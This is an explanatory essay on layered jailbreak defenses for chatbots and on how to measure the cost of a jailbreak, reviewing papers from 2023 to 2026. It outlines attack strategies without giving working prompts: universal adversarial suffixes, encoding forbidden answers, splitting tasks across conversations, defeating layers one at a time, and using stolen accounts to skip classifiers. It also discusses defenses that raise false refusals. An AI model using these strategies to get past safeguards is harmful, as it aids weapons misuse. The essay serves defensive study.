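# Layered jailbreak defenses since 2024 as a test of pessimistic robustness forecasts

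## What are jailbreaks, and what is a layered defense?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and chatbots built on such models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini) will answer questions on almost any subject. Their developers want them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical or biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The basic protection against misuse is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Since 2024, several developers have added separate safeguards: classifiers that sort text into permitted and forbidden, account monitoring, and quick fixes once someone finds a jailbreak. A layered defense combines safety training with such safeguards.

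### The precedent from image recognition

Much of the pessimism about jailbreaks comes from an older problem. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network give it a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every image they tried, usually one too slight for a person to notice, and many of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately. They called these inputs adversarial examples. Over the next decade, researchers repeatedly proposed defenses that others broke with adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to defeat a particular defense. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten detection methods in an early set. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense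 of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then examined nine defenses that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on obscuring the gradient, the signal that shows an attacker which way to change each pixel. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. By 2020 nearly every new defense came with an adaptive test by its own inventors, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen they selected for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The best-known defense that still works, though only partly, is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. On a standard set of small images, Athalye and colleagues reported 47% accuracy under attack, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on unaltered images.

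*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's models, treats jailbreaking as the language-model version of this unsolved problem. But attacking a language model differs from attacking an image classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an image attacker works under an agreed limit (for example, no pixel may change by more than 8 steps out of 255) and succeeds when the label is wrong, whereas a jailbreaker may type anything and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Text also consists of discrete symbols, so an attacker cannot change it gradually like a pixel, and skilled people have often found worse failures than automated search has. The defender might have one advantage with a chatbot, which only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, while an image classifier has to label every picture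 correctly. Rando and colleagues mention this argument but doubt that it makes the problem easy, since an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

### From refusals to universal jailbreaks

Developers train a chatbot in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, and can pick up dangerous knowledge. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples and on judgments of its answers, which makes helpful replies more likely and makes refusal the most likely reply on forbidden subjects. Fine-tuning generally changes how the model tends to reply without removing the dangerous knowledge, so some inputs can still get the model to give a forbidden answer instead of refusing. These inputs are called jailbreaks.

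A jailbreak that works on only one request may do little damage. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic reasons that a non-expert trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need substantial guidance, with dozens of questions over weeks or months. Having to find a new jailbreak for each question would slow that person down. A universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, removes that obstacle, and if its finder publishes it, other people can use it too. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) demonstrated an earlier counterpart in image research, a single faint pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most photographs it is added to.

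Studies differ on how many questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Anthropic is most concerned about jailbreaks that draw detailed and accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier contest for outside attackers that set a stricter threshold, requiring one jailbreak to get detailed answers to all ten questions.

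Anthropic chose to focus its safeguards on preventing sustained help. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they do not aim to withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Anthropic also concedes that its protection is weaker against a novice who might get a usable plan from a short exchange and carry it out without further help, though it considers this less likely than a novice relying on sustained help.

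### One request, layer by layer

A user might ask a well-defended chatbot for help with one step in making a biological weapon, using a jailbreak to disguise the request. The defenses described here are largely those Anthropic introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The prompt goes first to an input classifier, a separate model that estimates whether a text belongs to a forbidden category. Anthropic uses constitutional classifiers. According to the company, its staff write rules on what is allowed and what is not, then use a language model to generate many example prompts and answers from those rules, some in other languages and some in the style of known jailbreaks. They train the classifier on this synthetic data. If the classifier flags the prompt, the system blocks the exchange.

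A prompt that gets through reaches the chatbot's own model, which may still refuse. Developers are still working to strengthen this layer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in an in-house set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the model complies, an output classifier checks the answer and can block it before the user sees it. Attackers therefore have to disguise the answer as well as the question, and the answer must still be useful after they remove the disguise.

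If a jailbreak works and the user gets an answer, slower and more powerful classifiers review the conversation afterwards. They can't retract the answer, but they can reveal that a jailbreak is in use, and they outperform the real-time classifiers because no user is waiting for them. Staff can then investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and OpenAI treats accounts it considers higher risk more conservatively. Anthropic also pays outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. The credentials matter because Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from the real-time classifiers, and a thief could use a stolen account to avoid them too.

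In the last layer, called rapid response, developers detect new jailbreaks after deployment and update the defense to block them and their variants. Anthropic says that it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but fixing a more basic weakness may take weeks or months. A user who gets one answer with a jailbreak may therefore find it blocked a week later, before he has asked most of his questions.

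This approach is usually called defense in depth, and Anthropic describes each layer as a way to catch misuse that got past the earlier ones. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. If an input check and an output check each miss one jailbreak in ten and their misses are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both. If the same disguises fool both, one in ten still gets through. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) criticizes earlier work for assuming that layers fail independently because their mechanisms look different, without measuring whether they do. A test in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) gives some reason for caution. Ready-made classifiers placed around one of Meta's Llama models helped somewhat, but an automated attack still succeeded more than half the time.

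### What an outsider can see

The user in this example sees only an answer, a refusal, or a notice that the system has blocked the exchange. The user sees no sign of later monitoring unless the company acts on the account, and can notice a patch only when an attack that used to work fails. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update closed models without announcing it, so outside researchers often cannot tell which version they are testing or repeat an earlier result.

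An attacker in this position has black-box access and sees only the system's responses. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns input into output) and its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes). That attacker can follow gradients, as the image researchers did, and can alter the model itself.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get white-box access to the model, and most of the layers disappear. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, explains why in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Basic techniques easily remove the trained refusals, whoever runs the model can switch off the classifiers around it, and the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host. The developer also has no accounts to monitor. A full layered defense is therefore possible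 only when a company keeps the weights to itself, and in a later risk report Anthropic lists the security of the weights alongside classifiers, monitoring and rapid response.

### How developers test a defense

In red-teaming, people attack a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. The red-teamers may be employees, contractors, government testers or volunteers. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a flaw. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its classifiers, with higher rewards for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers.

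The most common measure in the literature is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attack attempts, that get a harmful answer. When Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 86% with safety training alone and 4.4% with constitutional classifiers added. Such a rate applies only to the prompts tested, and an attacker who studies the system and adapts to it can succeed far more often. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) reports attack success rates above 90% for most of 12 defenses, the majority of which had originally been reported to have rates near zero.

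Grading can also introduce errors. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and Rando and colleagues warn that many such set-ups count anything short of a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the answer is harmless. Conversely, a defense whose output filter resembles the grader may score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the grader overlooks.

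An attack success rate means little without the number of false refusals (refusals of harmless requests), because a system that refused every request would have a rate of zero. Changes that lower the attack success rate often increase false refusals. In the tests on Llama, one of the added classifiers markedly increased refusals on a set of prompts designed to expose excessive caution. Anthropic reports in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for its model Claude Sonnet 5 that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor on cyber-related coding tests, but also refused more legitimate ones.

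### Two ways to judge the result

Athalye and colleagues wrote in 2018 that an attacker needs to show only one attack that works, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Image researchers judged defenses by that standard, and it shaped what many of them expected of language models. Developers of layered defenses set themselves a lower standard. Anthropic interprets its own policy as requiring "significant obstacles" to the most likely routes to harm, and says explicitly that the policy does not promise complete protection.

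How well jailbreak defenses appear to work depends on the standard used to judge them. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so all of them fail equally if the standard is that no jailbreak exists. But the Institute also recorded how long its experts needed to get answers to requests about biological misuse from two models released six months apart. For one model, they needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness. For the other, they needed more than 7 hours, about forty times as long, and had to develop a new jailbreak. This comparison covers only two models in one of the most heavily defended domains, and expert hours are only one measure of the effort a jailbreak takes.

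## What did the pessimistic forecasts predict?

Most of the pessimistic writing about jailbreaks appeared between April and July 2023, before circuit breakers or constitutional classifiers existed. The researchers mainly studied models that had safety training and, at most, a simple filter. Few made forecasts in the strict sense. They offered a conjecture, a hypothesis about causes, several proofs and some warnings, without attaching probabilities.

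### A conjecture and its confirmation

In June 2023, automated text attacks on safety-trained models mostly failed. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two of the best white-box attacks on Vicuna, an open chat model fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. The attacks could insert 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and succeeded at most 8% of the time. To find out whether the safety training was working or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases on an older model, GPT-2, using only cases where a brute-force search had already found an input that worked. The stronger attack solved only 11% of these cases, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

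The researchers then attacked models that accept images as well as text, and succeeded every time. Such a model converts images into the same kind of numerical vectors that it uses for words, so some vectors could make it produce harmful output. It was still unclear whether an attacker could get the same effect by typing. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack "may be able to induce harmful output" from an aligned model, but said they could not prove it. They were more confident that the alignment techniques of the day, which took no account of inputs optimized by an attacker, were "unlikely to succeed" in eliminating the risks. But they left open whether the lessons of image research would carry over to language models.

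A month later, a team that included two of the same researchers confirmed the prediction. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) improved the automated search and got Vicuna to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviors. The attacks, developed on open models, also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen. They succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 66% against Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% against Claude. The researchers suspected that the GPT models did badly partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled them. Claude's low figure may therefore partly reflect how much less it resembles Vicuna, so it is only weak evidence of a better defense.

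Zou and colleagues implied that attackers would keep winning, but did not state this as a forecast. They noted that hardly anyone uses the best image defenses in practice, because these defenses need a lot of computation, reduce accuracy on ordinary images and stop only a narrow class of attacks. They wrote that how the contest between attack and defense would go for language models "remains to be seen", but that "historical precedent suggests" looking for "rigorous wholesale alternatives" to repairing a model after it has learned harmful things.

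### Why safety training might fail by design

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. A developer trains the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request for which refusing would conflict with the other two aims. The second is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

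They tested these ideas with 30 jailbreak methods, nearly all of which needed only ordinary chat access. They tried them on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. On a further 317 requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks, at least one of the three best methods worked on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. They counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not grade its accuracy, so these figures measure how often the attacks got past the models' refusals, not how much dangerous help an attacker would have got. Claude also showed the limits of targeted training. It refused every attack based on role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other methods still worked on all 32 requests.

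Wei and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks "may be inherent to existing safety training methods". They argued more firmly that larger models and more data would not solve the problem. Competing objectives result from what the developer rewards in training, whatever the model's size. The second problem could get worse with scale, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input. For example, GPT-4 could follow requests in an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read, and it sometimes answered harmful ones. The researchers also anticipated an arms race in which attackers would use models to defeat the models' own safeguards. These claims are the closest the 2023 papers come to forecasts.

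"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argued that safeguards may have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter built on a weaker model will miss whatever the weaker model can't understand. The paper called this safety-capability parity. If it is right, a small classifier in a layered defense should fail against attacks that exploit the larger model's extra abilities. The paper left open whether developers could automate finding and patching jailbreaks.

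### Can a filter recognize every forbidden answer?

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gave three arguments that filters around a model can't be reliable when they judge the meaning of a text. The paper used "censorship" for any method by which a provider restricts a model's inputs or outputs.

They began with Rice's theorem, a classical result in the theory of computation. It shows that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Chatbots read and write programs, so no filter can correctly sort every program into permitted and forbidden by what it would do. They acknowledged that the theorem strictly applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, but pointed out that detecting malicious software is hard in practice too.

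*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, which run programs on a computer. It proves that no automatic guardrail can both block every dangerous program and let every harmless one through. A guardrail can still do either one alone. For instance, it can stop every dangerous program by blocking all programs. The paper also shows that no finite blacklist can cover all dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many.

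Glukhov and colleagues' second argument also holds for texts of limited length. Suppose that a user and a model share a code that turns instructions for a weapon into a soup recipe. The filter receives only the recipe, which the user then decodes. Any harmless text could be the encoded form of a forbidden one, so a filter without the code can't establish that any answer is harmless and has to block every answer or none. The proof assumes that the model can apply any such code accurately, and the researchers noted that the models of 2023 often made mistakes on tasks like this. It also assumes that the filter checks only the answer. The researchers acknowledged that the strict result doesn't hold for a filter that checks the question and the answer together, and they did not consider monitors that read the model's internal activations.

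The third argument is that attackers can divide a forbidden task into harmless parts, request each part in a separate conversation and assemble the results. A filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives the whole task. But the attacker must already know what the parts are and how they fit together, as Glukhov and colleagues conceded, so the method is more useful to experts than to the novices Anthropic's safeguards are largely meant to stop.

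The researchers concluded that censorship "will be unable to provide safety or security guarantees" unless the provider severely restricts what the model can do. This prediction is confident, but it is about guarantees, so a filter that stops nearly every attacker would be consistent with it.

### Proofs that some prompt always works

Two years earlier, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems of this kind in *Impossibility Results in AI*. They concluded that the deductive ones rule out "100%-guarantees for security", and that some theorems don't apply widely because they are too specific or depend on unstated assumptions. Both points help in interpreting two proofs that deal directly with harmful prompts.

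Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one ill behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability the model gives a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the text's probabilities under the ill-behaved and well-behaved sources, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt then changes the weights. If it contains sentences more typical of the ill-behaved source, the model continues the text more as that source would.

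The main assumption is that the two sources remain distinguishable. On average, each further sentence drawn from the ill-behaved source must raise the logarithm of the odds in its favor by more than some fixed amount, β. After n sentences, the odds are then typically at least

α/(1 − α) × e^(βn)

and this grows without limit unless α is exactly zero. For example, suppose that α is one in a million and that each sentence doubles the odds. Twenty sentences make the two sources about equally likely, and thirty favor the ill-behaved one by about a thousand to one. So, within this framework, a long enough prompt can elicit any behavior that safety training has made rare but not removed. With some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models protected by a fixed safety prompt and to attacks spread over a conversation.

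Besides proving that such a prompt exists, the researchers describe how to construct one, estimate how long it must be, and report constructing prompts that worked on Meta's LLaMA models. The estimate is discouraging for safety training. In the example above, if training made the bad behavior a thousand times rarer, an attacker would need only about ten more sentences. But even a short prompt may be hard to find, because the attacker needs sentences typical of the ill-behaved source, and with black-box access he may have to find them by trial and error. The proof also covers only the model, while a real attacker may face a classifier that reads the prompt as it grows, a ban on his account, or a patch that arrives before he has finished.

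Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reached a broader conclusion in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) by adapting the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. He treats a system's guardrails as a checker that looks for proofs about forbidden prompts. Anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless padding, so there are infinitely many of them. For any number n, some are therefore too complex for any program of n bits or fewer to produce. If the checker could prove this about a particular prompt, a short program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a proof, then print the prompt. For large n, this program would be much shorter than n bits, yet it would have produced a prompt that no program of n bits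 or fewer can produce. The checker therefore can't prove, for large n, that any particular prompt is this complex.

Vassilev infers from this that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, and he gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. The inference is open to question because the checker fails to prove how complex a forbidden prompt is, and the proof doesn't show that it must also fail to recognize the prompt as forbidden. The conclusion also can't apply to every guardrail, since one that blocked all prompts would let no jailbreak through, but it is more plausible for systems that people can still use.

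Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't indicate how hard the prompt is to find. Vassilev says that his proof gives attackers no method for finding it. He adds that updating a policy with new rules makes their task harder, because prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. He later published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, from June 2026, reports that he recommends constant red-teaming, an update after each discovery, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Although his proof is the most sweeping of these, he judges defenses by the resources an attack requires, and his stated goal is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He expects this to be expensive and to provide only partial security.

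### The warning of 2025

Rando and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, returned to the subject in February 2025, after developers had begun to add separate safeguards. They first titled their paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The version for a 2026 conference has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, but in the text they caution only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress".

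In response to objections to this view, the paper accepts that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones, and that complex systems of safeguards have clearly helped protect users from harmful content. But it argues that this is progress against average attacks, and that robustness against the worst case has "barely improved", since most models still produce harmful output under attack. It also argues that secrecy and complexity prevent outsiders from testing a defense properly, so nobody can tell how much of the apparent improvement is real.

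Much of their warning is about measurement, and it would be weaker if outsiders could reliably track how strong defenses are. The resources an attacker needs also fall between their two categories. This measure concerns the worst case, because it assumes a capable attacker who is trying to succeed, but it can show gradual improvement, unlike a record of whether the attacker succeeded.

### The early case for judging by cost

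In 2023, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argued in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that critics were asking too much of safety training, and called the "hand wringing" over its failures misguided. By model alignment they meant technical changes to the model itself, chiefly reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of fine-tuning that relies on people's judgments of the model's answers. They considered this essential to the commercial success of chatbots, but objected to treating it as a catch-all solution. They thought it unsurprising that determined users could jailbreak a model, because alignment was never suited to preventing this and protection had to come from elsewhere.

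A later essay on the same site, *AI safety is not a model property*, says that aligning and red-teaming models is not useless, but that safety has to be "much broader than looking at models alone". It makes an exception for content that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which it says models should refuse to produce.

Glukhov and colleagues reached a similar position from their proofs. They pointed out that computer security often deals with problems that have no complete solution, and manages the risk by controlling access and monitoring users. They wanted developers to treat harmful output the same way. They rejected the idea that a better classifier could solve the problem, but allowed that machine-learning detectors "can make it harder for attackers". They did not say how much harder would be enough, or how to measure it.

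### Four claims to test

These works support four different claims, which are easy to run together under the general idea that jailbreaks are unsolvable. Each needs different evidence.

The forecast that a break always exists is the best supported of the four and the least informative. Failed attacks can't refute it, since the attacks that Carlini and colleagues tested missed most of the solutions known to exist. A mathematical proof of security could refute it, but would require a formal definition of a harmful answer, which nobody has. A developer might also refute it by removing the dangerous knowledge from a model altogether, which would leave nothing to elicit. Otherwise, the strongest evidence against it would be a long record of failure by skilled, well-paid attackers with white-box access.

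Wei and colleagues make the main argument that safety training alone cannot prevent jailbreaks. Their argument would be weaker if skilled attackers could find no universal jailbreak for a model without classifiers, monitoring or patching, even with methods unlike any in its training. If models became steadily harder to jailbreak simply by growing larger, that would weaken their argument about scale in particular. The success of a layered defense would not count against their claim, because the added layers might be responsible for it.

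A bolder claim is that adaptive attacks defeat each new defense. It comes from image research, where *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defenses had been tested incorrectly or incompletely. A single defense would refute the claim if it lastingly withstood attackers who knew how it worked and had the time and incentive to adapt. The result also depends on what counts as defeat, since a defense might fail on one harmful question and still prevent a universal jailbreak.

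The claim that jailbreaks will continue to take little effort or money is harder to find in print. The 2023 papers mainly imply it by showing how little their own attacks required. Matt Fredrikson, one of Zou's co-authors and now also head of a security company, came close to making the claim in a May 2026 news report carried by The Indian Express, saying that determined people can bypass guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort". The same article describes a 2025 test in which researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. Their misinformation prompts always worked on the models from Meta and DeepSeek, and more than 80% of their attacks on the Google and OpenAI models succeeded. An Anthropic spokesperson said of the company's layers that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". The test is good evidence that some jailbreaks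 are cheap, but much weaker evidence about subjects such as biological weapons, where developers have concentrated their defenses.

Results would count against this claim only if jailbreaking took more effort from one system to the next when equally skilled attackers tried the same requests and had to meet the same threshold. The increase would also have to last as automated attacks improve and people share what they find.

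## How can the cost of a jailbreak be measured?

Other branches of security measured defenses by the attacker's cost long before chatbots existed. Jailbreak researchers have begun to borrow this approach, but they don't yet agree on a unit.

### Safes, locks and bounties

No safe is impenetrable. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, explains that raters instead compare safes by how long a burglar would need, what tools he would have to bring and what evidence he would leave. When he wrote, the best ratings from Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organization, were for only 15, 30 and 60 minutes. These times are short because the testers assume a skilled burglar working in a laboratory with the best equipment on the market. A container that the US government rates at zero minutes against force may take an hour or more to open in the field. A rating may also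 cover only part of the safe. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), for example, defines its TL-15 class by a test attack on the door and front face.

Combination locks are rated by how many hours they should withstand an expert trying to work out the combination. Locks in the top American class should last at least twenty hours. Most commercial safes have a cheaper class of lock, which protects well only against people who don't know the technique.

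Blaze warns against treating any of these times as a guarantee. They aren't lower bounds, because a new tool could shorten them, and they aren't much use as upper bounds, because burglars rarely work in such good conditions. He uses them mainly to compare safes. The same caution applies to jailbreaks. If red-teamers need ten hours, a technique published next month might reduce that to one, while a criminal whose accounts the company keeps closing might need far longer.

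Computer security has a similar concept, the work factor, which *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) describes as the computational effort an adversary must expend to breach a system. It suits cryptography, where analysts can estimate the effort required by the fastest known attack. Ordinary software has no such calculation, so Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed using a market. He defined the cost to break a system as the "lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it, and argued that a company could estimate this by offering rewards.

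Suppose a company pays $5,000 for a flaw in a competitor's product. A criminal could have bought the same flaw for the same price, so breaking the product costs at most $5,000. Finding a lower bound takes longer. The company offers a fixed reward for every flaw in its own product and repairs each one until the reports stop. Finding another flaw then presumably costs at least as much as the reward, because anyone who could do it for less would have claimed the money. To avoid overpaying, the company can start with a low reward and raise it gradually. Ozment, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, later analyzed this scheme as an auction and used auction theory to improve it, but also identified some fundamental problems with the idea.

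Anthropic's bug bounties make it possible to apply Schechter's reasoning to jailbreaks. His upper bound carries over fairly well, since a company that pays for a universal jailbreak learns that somebody was willing to supply one at that price. The lower bound is more doubtful because it depends on repairs eventually using up the supply of flaws. A chatbot accepts any text and still has the dangerous knowledge after a repair, so the supply may never run out. An unclaimed reward is also weak evidence unless the people best able to claim it knew about the offer and thought it worth their time.

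### From success rates to expected effort

The attack success rate does not measure effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that an attack that works on the first query counts as much as one that uses up the attacker's whole budget. Two models that attackers always break eventually would both have a rate of 100%, even if one took ten times the effort.

A simple way to turn a success rate into a cost starts with the share p of candidate attacks that work. If an attacker tries candidates at random until one succeeds, the expected number of trials is

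1/p

If one candidate in a thousand works, an attacker needs a thousand trials on average. About 37% of such attackers would still have nothing after a thousand trials, and one who wanted a 95% chance of success would have to plan for about three thousand. Small differences between low success rates are important because the average number of trials is inversely proportional to the success rate. A reduction from 2% to 0.5% quadruples the attacker's work, though it may look minor on a chart.

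The formula assumes the attacker learns nothing from his failures, which is often wrong. Suppose a model's trained refusals and a separate classifier each let through one candidate in a hundred, and their misses are unrelated. An attacker trying candidates at random would need 10,000 trials on average to get past both. But a refusal written by the model usually looks different from a notice that the system has blocked the exchange, so he may be able to tell which layer stopped him. If he can defeat one layer first, keep what worked and then defeat the other, he needs only about 200 trials. The number of trials needed to break a layered defense therefore depends partly on how much its responses reveal.

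*TRACE* (2026) generalizes the formula to any unit of effort. It divides the attacker's average budget per request by the attack success rate, which gives the expected cost of each successful jailbreak. It then divides this by the cost for the same model without the defense. Suppose attackers spend an average of 20 queries per request on a defended model and succeed 5% of the time. Each success then takes 400 queries. If they spend 4 queries per request on the undefended model and succeed 80% of the time, each success takes 5, so a jailbreak takes 80 times as many queries with the defense. The ratio holds only for the attack that produced it, and an attack designed against the defense could give a much lower ratio. The ratio also averages over many requests, so it can hide weak points. *Risk Under Pressure* reports that attackers' total cost can rise while some categories of harm remain disproportionately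 easy to reach.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* instead discounts each success by an amount that grows with the square of the number of extra steps it took. Failures count as zero, and the score is the average over all requests. This score is convenient for ranking attacks but less useful for estimating the cost of a jailbreak, because the researcher chooses how steep the discount is, and because a system that attackers break rarely but quickly can get the same score as one they break often but slowly.

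### Hours, queries, dollars and accounts

Expert hours are the nearest equivalent to the ratings on locks. The UK AI Security Institute used them to compare one model that took 10 minutes to jailbreak with another that took more than 7 hours. They include the time spent thinking and on dead ends, which a count of queries misses. But an hour of one person's work may be worth ten of another's, and experts get faster with practice and better tools, so an unchanged system can appear to weaken over time. Hours are also hard to interpret when software does most of the searching. If the experts give up, the hours they spent are only a minimum for the time a jailbreak would take.

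Some developers measure finds per thousand queries, which is the share p multiplied by a thousand. They can calculate this rate from their logs and use it to compare fairly a system that received a million test queries with one that received ten thousand. The rate doesn't account for the skill behind each query. A specialist might spend a day on one prompt, while a program sends thousands of slight variations. The rate also depends on what qualifies as a find, which could range from a single leaked fact to a universal jailbreak, which is much more serious.

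*Risk Under Pressure* measures effort as the total number of arithmetic operations during an attack. This works well for comparing automated attacks, but it is a poor guide to the effort of a person writing prompts by hand, who mainly spends time.

Dollars seem to offer a common unit for the cost of a jailbreak, though any estimate depends heavily on how the attacker is assumed to behave. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) bases its estimates on the price of one query, the share of candidate jailbreaks that work and how the attacker tests them. A jailbreak that works once may not be universal, and confirming that it is can take dozens or hundreds of queries. The leaderboard therefore calculates one price for an attacker who gives every candidate the full test and another for an attacker who first tries each candidate on eight samples and drops it unless at least half succeed.

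Screening candidates before testing them in full can save an attacker a lot of money. Suppose one candidate in fifty is universal, a full test takes 100 queries, and each query costs five cents. Testing all fifty in full takes 5,000 queries, or $250. If the attacker first screens them with 400 queries and only the universal one passes, the full test brings the total to 500 queries, or $25. Neither figure includes the labor of inventing the candidates, which might be the largest expense for a new kind of attack and almost nothing for someone who copies them from a public collection.

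The number of accounts an attacker loses to bans reflects the effect of monitoring, which the other units largely leave out. If an attacker needs 10,000 trials, nearly all of them blocked, and the company closes an account after 100 blocked prompts, he will lose about a hundred accounts. How much this matters depends on how easily he can replace them. The loss may hardly matter to an attacker who buys stolen credentials in bulk, but it could stop an attacker if the company checks each customer's identity. Counting bans also misses attackers who search for jailbreaks on other systems. Zou and colleagues, for instance, developed their 2023 attacks on open models, where nobody could ban them, before trying the attacks on commercial chatbots.

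### One discovery, many users

These units mostly measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, but one person can find it and many others can use it. If discovery costs F, N people use the jailbreak, and each use costs m (for the queries and any accounts lost along the way), the cost per use is

F/N + m

Ignoring m, a jailbreak that costs $3,000 to discover costs $3 each if 1,000 people share it, but $300 per use if the developer patches it after 10 uses. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from how long the jailbreak lasted and how widely its finder shared it, even though it was equally hard to find in both cases.

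Schechter made a similar point about theft in a footnote. He wrote that a system costing $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief who wants money, but only if the thief can't spread that cost over ten or more thefts.

F/N is an average and may not match what any user pays. An enthusiast may spend $3,000 worth of his time on a jailbreak and publish it for free, so everyone else pays only m. A criminal group that keeps its jailbreak secret pays the full $3,000 itself, though the secrecy may delay the patch. Each new user lowers the average cost but gives the developer another chance to notice the jailbreak.

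The formula also treats each person's use as a single event, while a weapons project might need dozens of answers. Suppose a user working alone needs 50 answers and the developer patches each jailbreak after it has produced 10. The user then needs five jailbreaks, which cost $15,000 in total if each is as hard to find as the first. If each patch blocks only the exact jailbreak it was written for, slight variations on the first may work, and the later four could cost much less.

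### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak may also make the model less capable. The disguise that gets a request past the safeguards can lead to a worse answer than the model could otherwise have given. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax.

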